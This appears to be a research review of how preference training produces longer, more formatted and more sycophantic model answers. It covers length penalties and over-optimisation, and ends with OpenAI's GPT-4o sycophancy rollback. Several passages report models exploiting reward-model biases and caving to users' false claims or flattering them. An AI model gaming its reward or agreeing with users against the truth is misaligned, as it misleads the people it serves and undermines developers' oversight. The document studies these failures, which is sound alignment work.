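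If reward models easily learned raters' secondary preferences, they should predict people's choices well when correctness is equal. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this for creative writing in *Beyond Correctness*, using WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese. They removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear violations of the prompt, and excluded pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators then rated the remaining texts for qualities such as originality, style and emotional effect.

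Four conventional reward models, which output a score directly, predicted the annotators' preferences with an average accuracy of 52.7%, where chance is 50%. Fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9%. Accuracy varied widely by genre. One reward model scored 81.8% on Chinese poetry and 21.7% on English scripts. The three reward models that write out their reasoning first averaged about 65% across both languages. The paper highlights 81.8% for this kind of model, but only one model reached it, and only in English. Two of the conventional models have identical English scores in every genre, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

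These results are evidence against a simple form of the hypothesis, in which reward models learn whatever raters prefer once correctness no longer separates the answers. A preference affects the score only if it is consistent across many prompts and depends on something the model can detect. A numbered list is easy to recognise and looks much the same in answers about sleep and tax. What makes a poem original differs from poem to poem, and a flourish that improves a eulogy may spoil a product manual. Labels based on such judgments can push the weights in conflicting directions and have little net effect.

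However, the benchmark does not show that these preferences were too inconsistent to learn. The annotators saw clear differences, giving the preferred English texts an average of 2.9 out of 3 and the others 1.6. Style is also much of what a comparison of creative writing should measure. The reward models had learned from other people's choices on other kinds of prompts, where correctness often mattered. They might do much better after training on expert judgments of writing.

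A reward model with near-chance accuracy can still have secondary preferences. A model that always favoured the text with more headings would score about 50% if headings were unrelated to what the annotators liked, but training on its scores would still produce more headings. These reward models probably did not follow length closely in creative writing, however. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, with a smaller difference in medians (962 and 792), so a model that chose the longer text might well have beaten chance.

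In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied open-ended questions with many acceptable answers. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 judgments for each of 500 pairs, enough to distinguish answers that people agree are equally good from answers that divide them. People often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Scores from reward models, LLM judges and language models' own probabilities correlated less well with the average human rating both on answers of similar quality and on answers where people disagreed most.

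Part of that drop is statistical, because a correlation falls when the range of quality narrows, even if a rater is no less accurate. If the correlation is 0.6 across all answers, halving the spread of quality while the rater's errors stay the same lowers it to about 0.35. Where people disagree, their average is also a less precise measure of what people in general would prefer. The results show that automated scores predict human preferences less well in close cases, but they don't show that the raters switch to different criteria.

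*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes three other results in that paper, about how alike models' answers are and whether prompting can make them more varied. It does not challenge the comparison with human ratings.

Jiang and colleagues worry that reward models give different scores to answers that people on average find equally good, so training favours one of them for no good reason. The effect on a model depends on whether the scores favour the same features across prompts. If a reward model gives higher scores to a particular metaphor about time on one prompt and to an unrelated feature on the next, training will make each answer more predictable without giving the model a general style. If the longer or more heavily formatted answer usually gets the higher score, training will push the model toward longer and more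 heavily formatted answers on every prompt.

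## Length and formatting across training rounds

Researchers have tracked length over training more closely than most secondary features, and the timing of its growth is a clue to the cause. In the additive model with constant weights, length grows steadily from the first round, and saturation becomes visible only when quality levels off. If raters or reward models also give length more weight when answers are nearly tied, growth should speed up in later rounds. If most of the growth comes at the start, while quality is still rising fast, saturation is unlikely to be the main cause.

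### Growth by round

In an extreme case, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds. In the first round, they ran DPO on the two answers that GPT-4 had ranked highest for each prompt in an existing data set. In the next two rounds, the latest checkpoint generated two answers to each prompt and a fixed reward model chose between them. Each round used the latest checkpoint as its reference, which lets small biases accumulate. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0, with and without a length penalty from the second round on.

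| Stage | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Round 1 | 2,058 | 30.5% | 29.4% |
| Round 3, no penalty | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% |
| Round 2, with penalty | 1,938 | 41.7% | 42.1% |
| Round 3, with penalty | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% |

Liu and colleagues write that the unpenalised model's length-controlled win rate is 12%, but their results list it as 45.5%. The 12 is most likely the difference between the model's two win rates, in percentage points.

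Without the penalty, answers grew by 50% in the first round and by about 65% per round after that. This faster growth fits the hypothesis, but whether quality had levelled off depends on the benchmark. The length-controlled win rate rose by 16 points after the first round, but the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, fell from 22.1% to 18.1% without the penalty and to 20.7% with it. The longest answers contained meaningless repetition, so the extra length was probably making them worse by then.

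The pairs also changed after the first round, from other models' answers to the model's own, and this change can lengthen answers by itself. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B for a single round on 60,000 pairs of either other models' answers or its own, with the same prompts and ranking model. Its answers averaged 1,623 characters after training on other models' answers and 2,198, or 35% more, after training on its own. The length-controlled win rate was also higher after training on its own answers, at 23.7% compared with 20.8%.

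Shen and colleagues suspect that the model's own answers were too similar. The chosen and rejected answers scored 0.86 on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.64 for answers from other models. A ranking model may have trouble ordering such pairs correctly, and they think DPO then responds too strongly to the small differences and produces long, uninformative answers. This explanation is close to the hypothesis, except that the near-ties come from sampling both answers from one model, and a weak model would produce them too. They didn't test the idea by varying the similarity, and Wang and colleagues' theorem implies that similar answers produce small updates. Both the explanation and the theorem could be right if length is one of the few things that still differ consistently between the answers.

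Other results from the same paper are weak evidence against saturation as the cause. Stronger base models generally had fewer length problems, even though their better answers should have produced more near-ties. But the models also differed in their earlier training, which could explain the result.

Length does not always keep growing. In Wang and colleagues' self-rewarding runs, growth had almost stopped by the fourth iteration. Shen and colleagues list a final average of 1,967 characters for a version of Llama 3 8B trained by self-rewarding.

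Length growth is still a problem with newer models. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), an account of building a company's in-house model, reports that one stage of DPO lengthened Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. When the developers switched to reinforcement learning, the model exploited the reward model's bias toward long answers until they added a length penalty and a stronger KL penalty. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with a reward model doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Length rose throughout training.

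### How length penalties work

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the kind of penalty that Liu and colleagues used. They charge a price α for each token, so that the objective becomes

E[r(x, y) − α·|y|] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where |y| is the answer's length in tokens. The optimal model is the earlier closed-form solution with r − α·|y| in place of r. Solving for the reward therefore adds α·|y| to the usual DPO formula, and the loss becomes

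−log σ(β·m + α·(|y_chosen| − |y_rejected|))

Here m measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model.

The new term makes the model learn less from chosen answers that are longer than the rejected ones and more from those that are shorter. At the start of a round, m is zero, so ordinary DPO gives each pair a weight of 0.5 in the update. Liu and colleagues set α to 0.02, so if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, the length term is 2 and the weight drops to 0.12. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88, about seven times the weight in the longer case.

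In effect, the developer assumes that length explains part of the rater's choice and trains the model on the rest. They have to choose α, and the method can't separate padding from useful detail. Here the penalty seems to have removed mostly padding, since the penalised model had a higher length-controlled win rate with answers about a third as long. But the penalised model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third. Without the same test on the unpenalised model, it's unclear whether the penalty or the preference training caused the drop.

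A fixed penalty per token also treats a request for an essay the same as a request for a date. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* instead bases the penalty on how an answer's length compares with that of a much larger model's answer to the same prompt. The penalty multiplies the reward by a factor that changes between length deviations of 10% and 30%. Together with the stronger KL penalty, this gave slightly better benchmark scores than DPO.

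The method in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* raised Qwen3-8B's score on an automated version of Arena-Hard from 77.2 to 92.8, while average length rose only from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens. During training, answers first became longer and then, once performance had stabilised, shorter again. The additive model predicts this, because when quality stops varying, whatever else affects the reward determines how answers change. Answers don't have to get longer when quality levels off, and here they got shorter because the reward also favoured brevity.

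### Other explanations for longer answers

Answers may grow longer during training for at least three reasons other than quality saturation. The reward model may learn to favour length early because length is easy to learn. It may misjudge answers longer than any in its training data. Or training may have optimized too hard against an imperfect reward. Each explanation implies a different pattern in when length should grow, and a different result if people labelled a fresh set of the current model's answers and the developer retrained the reward model on them.

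| Explanation | When length grows | After fresh labels |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Continues after quality levels off | Growth continues, because raters still break ties by length |
| Easy feature | Mostly early, before the model learns subtler features | Growth continues if longer answers still win more often |
| Error outside the data | Mainly once answers are longer than those in the comparisons | Growth stops or reverses |
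| Over-optimisation | As the model moves away from its reference, with quality eventually falling | Quality recovers until training finds new errors |

The last two overlap, since errors outside the data are a common reason for over-optimisation.

#### Length as an easy feature

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the reward gain from reinforcement learning comes from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on general questions with human labels, technical questions labelled by upvotes, and conversations with synthetic labels. They sorted answers from before and after training into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. These within-group increases accounted for only 2% of the total gain on general questions, 27% on conversations and 53% on technical questions. Most of the remaining gain came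 from a shift toward longer answers.

They also tried a reward that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length. Models trained this way beat the initial model in 56% of comparisons on general questions, 59% on technical questions and 64% on conversations. With the learned reward model, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges were language models, which may themselves favour length. But that doesn't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the initial model won only 48% on general questions. Those answers were longer than the ones from the length-trained model, at 141 tokens compared with 118. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to write more descriptively to reach the target.

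The researchers tracked how confidently the reward model ranked each training pair to find where its preference for length came from. Its confidence stayed near zero for most pairs. In most of the pairs it ranked confidently and correctly, people had preferred the longer answer, while in most of those it ranked confidently but wrongly, they had preferred the shorter one. On general questions, people had chosen the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet among answers to the same prompt, length and the reward model's score had a correlation of 0.72.

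The process resembles the one in the hypothesis, but it happened in a single round with weak models. The reward model couldn't learn what made one answer better, so most pairs were near-ties to it, and it relied on length.

Balancing the preference data by length helped in one of the three settings. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, at every length difference, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On technical questions, the trained model's answers then averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and beat those of the model trained on the full data 57% of the time. On conversations, the reward still followed length closely, with a correlation of 0.62 compared with 0.67 before balancing. On general questions, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance, so it had learned very little once length no longer helped.

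Park and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on timing. They trained Pythia 2.8B by DPO on a fixed set of human comparisons of dialogue and tested checkpoints during training. Within the first tenth of the first pass through the data, answers became almost twice as long and the win rate peaked. Answers then kept getting longer without any further gain in win rate. With a length penalty, the win rate rose steadily over two passes and ended higher than it did without the penalty, with answers almost half as long.

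The penalised run shows that the data still contained useful information about quality, although the unpenalised run alone might have suggested that quality had saturated and length had become dominant. Park and colleagues suggest that the unpenalised model learned length quickly and then failed to learn subtler features. The pairs also stayed the same throughout, so improvements in the model could not have narrowed the quality gap between the answers.

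#### Errors outside the training data

In the comparisons Park and colleagues used, chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones. They averaged 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in the dialogue data, and 37.9 versus 35.2 in a second data set of Reddit summaries. Models trained on either data set wrote answers about twice as long, well beyond the usual range in the data.

A made-up example shows how a slight preference can have such a large effect. Suppose an answer's true value is L − L²/4, where L is its length in hundreds of tokens, so value rises up to 200 tokens and then falls. If the comparisons only include answers of 50 to 150 tokens, longer is always better in the data, and a reward model that fits a straight line will learn that each extra 100 tokens adds 0.5. It will score a 400-token answer at about 2.2, although the answer's true value is 0, lower than the 0.75 of a 100-token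 answer. New comparisons between answers of 300 and 400 tokens would correct the mistake, because raters would prefer the shorter ones.

To look for such an error, Park and colleagues examined the implicit reward in DPO, β · log(π/π_ref). This reward had little or no relation to length on the answers in the data, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers that the trained model wrote. They conclude that the preference for length comes from applying the learned reward outside its training data.

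Some of that 30–46% may come from how the implicit reward is calculated. An answer's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens. When the trained model writes the answer, each token adds a positive amount on average, because a KL divergence is never negative. Longer answers therefore tend to get a higher implicit reward even if the model has no preference for length. The doubling in length doesn't depend on this calculation, so it is stronger evidence that something went wrong beyond the range of the data.

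#### Over-optimisation

Even a slightly wrong reward can cause problems if a developer optimises it hard enough. Gao and colleagues studied this in 2022 with a method that many later experiments adopted. A large "gold" model replaces human raters and provides the labels for training a small reward model. The researchers then train a language model against the small model while tracking the gold score. The small model's score keeps rising, but past some point the gold score starts to fall.

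In the additive model with normal distributions, errors that are independent of quality would slow improvement but not reverse it. Quality falls only if the reward favours something that becomes harmful in excess, such as length beyond 200 tokens in the example above.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, extended the method to four rounds. In each round, the latest model answered 1,000 prompts and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the new pairs. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimised the language model against it. Over-optimisation generally shrank from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold model's preferences, although a little remained after the fourth. For most versions of the method, improvement slowed after three rounds. Keeping the labels from all earlier rounds worked much better than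 using only the latest ones.

The language model's starting point mattered too. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was reliable but limited how far optimisation could go. Alternatives such as continuing from the latest model often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The unpenalised run in Liu and colleagues continued from the latest model and never updated its reward model, so errors could easily accumulate.

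Wolf and colleagues found that fresh labels made the learned reward more accurate even as improvement slowed. This favours the two explanations based on errors in the reward. But their experiment can't show whether raters who break ties by length would still push a model toward longer answers. If the gold model preferred length, a reward model that learned this preference would count as more accurate. The language model also had only 410 million parameters, so its answers were unlikely to be as close in quality as the hypothesis requires.

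The studies that track length most closely therefore suggest that it grows mainly because it is easy to learn and because the reward contains errors. Length grew early in training, on fixed preference pairs, or against a fixed reward model, and quality could often still improve when length was penalised. To test for saturation directly, a developer could take a late checkpoint from such a run and ask people to compare equally correct answers of different lengths. If they still prefer the longer ones, fresh labels won't stop answers from getting longer.

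### Markdown, punctuation and phrasing

Few experiments track formatting round by round. Zhang and colleagues did so in their online DPO runs, and found that reinforcement learning also increased formatting more than offline DPO did. They had planted a formatting bias in the reward model, so the runs show how training amplifies such a bias but not how often one arises naturally.

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, compared Markdown and em dashes in essays by twelve models. Freeburg argues that models learn to structure text from Markdown in their pretraining data, and that human feedback then amplifies this habit because raters like well-organised writing. But the study's only before-and-after comparison shows a decrease. Llama 3.1 8B used 28 Markdown features in about 8,200 words before post-training, and 5 in about 9,200 words after it. Em dashes fell from four to none. Post-training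 includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so the comparison doesn't show that raters caused the decrease.

Em dash and Markdown use doesn't rise steadily from one model to the next either. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes and 6.3 Markdown features per 1,000 words, while the later GPT-5.4 used 1.4 em dashes and no Markdown. A sample of published human essays averaged 3.2 em dashes. Developers may well have corrected the habit on purpose, in which case the trend is little evidence of what raters would have encouraged.

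The evidence on phrasing is better. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied the phrase "rather than", which appears about seven times as often in language-processing papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. They tested whether raters favour it in four preference datasets, adjusting for length. In the two datasets with human raters, an answer containing the phrase had 1.37 and 1.24 times the odds of winning, which means it would win an otherwise even comparison about 58% and 55% of the time. In the two with language-model raters, the ratios were only 1.09 and 0.99. Answers with the phrase may also differ in other ways that raters like.

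To isolate the phrase, Zamaraeva and colleagues gave four open reward models sentences from papers with and without the "rather than" clause. The models scored the version with the clause higher in 76–89% of cases. Much of this effect came from the extra length. When the researchers replaced the clause with another of the same length that made no contrast, the models still scored the original higher 67–71% of the time. The replacement also changed the content, so the contrast may not explain the higher scores.

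A mild preference like this could build into a habit, but Tülu 3 8B, the one model followed through training, shows no sign of it. Three of its checkpoints wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of real papers. The table gives the number of uses per 1,000 words in the first drafts.

| Checkpoint | Topics from 2019 papers | Topics from 2026 papers |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.44 |
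| After DPO | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| After training on verifiable rewards | 0.04 | 0.21 |

These rates rest on few examples because most of the papers didn't contain the phrase. GPT-6-sol, a commercial model, used it about twice per 1,000 words. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that commercial developers' preference data and training goals are responsible. In a single answer, using the phrase to rule out a cruder claim can look careful, so a rater may reward it. Readers get annoyed when they see it dozens of times, which a comparison of two short answers can't capture. If Zamaraeva and colleagues are right, preference training could make a phrase too common even if each rater's choice was reasonable.

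OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a rise in ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" to a reward meant to encourage its "Nerdy" personality. Use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that two thirds of the mentions came from users who had chosen that personality, which accounted for only 2.5% of responses. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same task.

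The habit also spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy prompt as in answers written with it. OpenAI then found many examples containing the words in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. It suspects a loop in which a model's own outputs become training examples and reinforce the habit. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

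This drift grew over several releases, as the hypothesis predicts, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't involve raters no longer seeing differences in quality. One misjudged reward for style was enough to start the drift, and imitation of earlier outputs may have kept it going.

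## Sycophancy as a tie-breaker or a preference that beats correctness

A rater's preference for agreeable answers can break a tie between two good answers, or it can outweigh correctness. As an example of a tie, suppose a user who is nervous about a job interview asks for advice. Two answers give the same sound tips, but one opens with reassurance, and the rater picks that one. In a case where agreeableness outweighs correctness, a user asks how long to take antibiotics for a cold. One answer suggests a week, the other explains that antibiotics don't work on colds, and the rater picks the one that suggests a week.

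Only tie-breaking fits the saturation hypothesis, because a rater who notices a mistake and still prefers agreement would do so in the first round too. But the rater in the antibiotics example may not have known that antibiotics don't treat colds, which would make the pair a case of rater-limited saturation.

Choosing the warmer of two sound answers is not sycophancy, since it sacrifices no accuracy. It can lead to sycophancy if a reward model learns from such choices to score agreement higher everywhere, even in answers that endorse a mistake. Such an answer may then outscore a correction if the reward model barely detects the mistake.

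### What people's choices favour

Researchers often attribute sycophancy to human feedback. An early source for this view is a regression in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023). The paper used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. The regression used these comparisons to predict raters' choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

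Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though truthfulness also helped an answer win. No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, or 0.24 in log-odds. Markdown's advantage on Arena was nearly 0.4, but the regression method used here pulls its estimates toward zero. Because the regression holds truthfulness constant, its results suggest that agreement with the user can break ties. Neither this regression nor Arena's style control can show whether a preference matters more when answers are nearly tied.

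Sharma and colleagues then tested agreement against correctness. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave to each being true. For each, they prepared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user, a bare correction, and a correction that explained the mistake. Claude 2's reward model scored the answer that agreed with the user above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

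The 95% figure is a poor measure of sycophancy. A person wrote the corrections, which gave no details, while each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples under a similar reward model. The reward model may have favoured the agreeing answers because they were fuller.

The comparison with explained corrections is fairer, and Sharma and colleagues repeated it with five crowd-workers per pair. The workers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves and were not allowed to look anything up, so many of those who chose the false answer were probably persuaded by it. That would be rater-limited saturation rather than a preference for flattery.

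The reward model also missed truthful answers that were available. When the researchers sampled 4,096 answers from a model instructed to agree, a perfect judge could find a truthful one for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions, but Claude 2's reward model gave its top score to a truthful answer for only about 25%.

Whether agreement is a secondary preference depends on whether the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to judge the validity of users' claims and to grade each answer's agreeableness on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge to explicit validation. The margins in the table are the share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

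| Data set | Chose the more agreeable answer | Equally agreeable | Chose the less agreeable answer | Margin on valid factual claims | Margin on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 overall; +4.1 | −2.3 |

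In 40–70% of pairs, both answers were equally agreeable, so agreeableness could not have decided the choice. In the other pairs, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. This preference is mild, and part of it is a primary preference for quality, because an answer that agrees with a valid claim is usually the better answer.

Arena's margin on invalid moral claims looks more like a preference that beats correctness, as might happen when a user wants to hear that a friend deserved a cruel message. However, a language model assigned the validity labels, and voters may have disagreed with its moral judgments. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that even data in which people mostly reward deserved agreement could teach a model to link agreement with reward more broadly. That mistake would not depend on the quality gap.

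### When the learned reward favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues' mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement to correction. It can be positive for users on both sides of a political question, because answers that agree with the user may score higher on either side. Balancing the data between the two sides therefore doesn't remove the bias.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often learned rewards favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a hesitant suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they sampled 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons.

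The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged the model. The share was similar for all three reward models. A reward model with no preference would favour agreement on about half the prompts, so these models favoured correction overall but often got individual prompts wrong.

The result may also reflect style, since the instruction to support the user may have produced a more encouraging tone, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. Some prompts had no error to correct, such as one where the user guesses that the model's favourite colour is blue. The list of templates also includes one where the user suggests the right answer.

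When Shapira and colleagues kept the highest-scoring of N answers (best-of-N sampling), these average scores predicted whether agreement rose or fell. This partly follows from the method, since picking answers by a score that favours agreement will tend to pick agreement. But the researchers had sorted the prompts using answers from a different language model, so the result also shows that the reward model's bias carried over from one model's answers to another's.

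An RL-trained version of the model in the test was also more sycophantic than the version before RL. This is weaker evidence, because the model's developers may have used a different reward.

### Why a model settled on the truth drifts little

How far training shifts a model toward agreement also depends on how often the model agrees to begin with. Let p be the reference model's chance of agreeing with the user's false belief on a given prompt. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers and m₀ the average over its correcting ones. At the KL-penalised optimum,

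change in the chance of agreeing = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀

This applies the covariance identity to a binary feature, whose variance is p(1 − p).

Under the formula, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by m₁/m₀. If that ratio is 3, a model that agreed 50% of the time will agree 75% of the time after training. One that agreed 10% of the time will rise to 25%, and one that agreed 1% of the time will rise only to 2.9%. Training reweights answers the model already gives, so it adds little agreement if the model almost never agrees. Raters also rarely get to choose between an answer that agrees and one that doesn't in that case, because two samples differ in this way in only 2% of pairs when p is 1%, compared with 50% when p is one half.

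As a model becomes surer of the facts, it produces fewer pairs in which the more agreeable answer is the less accurate one, so improvement should work against drift toward false agreement. It doesn't limit drift toward warmth in the same way, because two correct answers can still differ in tone. As quality saturates, drift should therefore be toward reassurance and praise rather than toward endorsing factual errors.

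The protection weakens over several rounds. If developers reset the reference model each round and the reward keeps the same tilt, a ratio of 3 becomes 81 after four rounds, and a model that agreed 1% of the time ends up agreeing 45% of the time.

A model can also answer a question correctly on its own and still have a high p, because p is its chance of agreeing with this user in this conversation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured knowledge and agreement separately, using multiple-choice questions and 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. It defined a model's firmness as how much higher the log-probability of the model's own answer was than that of the wrong answer, before the user suggested the wrong one.

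Post-training made the models much firmer, multiplying the typical lead by roughly two to twenty. When "I think the answer is X" came before the question, the post-trained models dropped a correct answer 12–52% of the time, but rarely one they held firmly. When the same sentence came after their answer, they switched to the user's answer 61–100% of the time. The post-trained OLMo 2 checkpoints gave up every answer in the firmest fifth. Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers, so post-training does not have to produce this behaviour.

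Yao and colleagues call this compliance because a model that weighed the user's claim as evidence would give up firmly held answers less often than loosely held ones. In the drift formula, certainty about a fact therefore keeps p low when a user mentions a mistaken belief in passing, but it often fails to when the user pushes back.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. On prompts with a false belief, the developer subtracts λ from the score of every agreeing answer, where, in terms of the KL strength β,

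λ = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀))

With β = 0.5 and a ratio of 3, λ is about 0.55. The penalty cancels the factor of 3, so the model agrees exactly as often after training as before. If the reward already favours correction, λ is zero and training can still reduce agreement. The penalised model is the closest in KL divergence to the model that training would have produced without the penalty, among all models that agree no more often than the reference model. The penalty therefore preserves as much as possible of whatever else the model learned.

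Calculating λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also derive a version with a single λ that holds agreement constant on average. They did not test either version, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a similar agreement score and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

In practice, the developer needs a detector that recognises both explicit and implied agreement, and has to know which of the user's beliefs are false. Without that knowledge, the penalty would also apply to agreement with true beliefs. Even a perfect penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so any sycophancy already in the reference model remains.

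### Sycophancy by training stage

Three papers from the second half of 2026 track sycophancy during the training of open models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 after every major stage. The table shows how the preference stage changed their sycophancy scores from the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

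| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user argues | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinions | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Validates the user or avoids directness when giving advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. The largest late increase, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, came during the reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards that followed the preference stage. If secondary preferences in late comparisons were the main source of sycophancy, the preference stage should account for more of it.

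Yang and colleagues also used the models' internal activations to score the training data for sycophancy. In all three families, the chosen answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones, so the comparisons slightly favoured sycophancy. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples during supervised fine-tuning as during preference training, and the four highest-scoring data sets in each family all came from supervised fine-tuning.

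These results don't fully rule out human raters as a source of sycophancy. Much of the fine-tuning data came from commercial models that had been through preference training. The open models could have picked up raters' preferences by imitating that data, and none of these tests could detect this.

Yao and colleagues' results help explain why researchers disagree about where sycophancy begins. Every base model they tested already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. But when the user only objected ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right"), the base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained checkpoint gave in more often than its base model. Tülu 3 gave in most often after supervised fine-tuning and less often after DPO, while OLMo 2 gave in more often after each stage.

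Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report the largest increase in sycophancy during a preference stage, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked OLMo 3 a thousand factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer in eleven ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after.

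Despite its size, this rise does not seem to support the hypothesis, because it was larger when the paired responses differed more in quality. Half of OLMo 3's main preference data consists of the pairs that match Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 0.6B to create a deliberately wide quality gap. Training on these pairs alone made the model more sycophantic than training on the full data did. Training on the other half, in which GPT-4.1 picked the winners from a varied pool of models, had less than half the effect of the full data.

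The labels didn't favour false agreement either. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed the user's premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time if the premise was false, compared with 87.3% if it was true. Only 11 examples in the data set involved a user correcting a fact, and none rewarded the model for giving up a right answer.

Blank and colleagues conclude that DPO taught the model to resemble the stronger teacher wherever it differed from the weaker one. Qwen3 32B gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers lowered the trained model's rate to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log of the ratio between their rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Larger teachers tended to be more sycophantic, so some of this correlation may come from the difference in size. Still, the experiment shows that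 preference training can make a model much more sycophantic even without near-ties or raters who prefer agreement.

The answers in Tülu 3's official DPO data came from a varied pool of models, and the DPO stage slightly reduced caving in all three papers. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, caving more than doubled instead.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

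The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

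OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared within days, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) adds that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, understood this to be the first time the company had added a reward based on user ratings.

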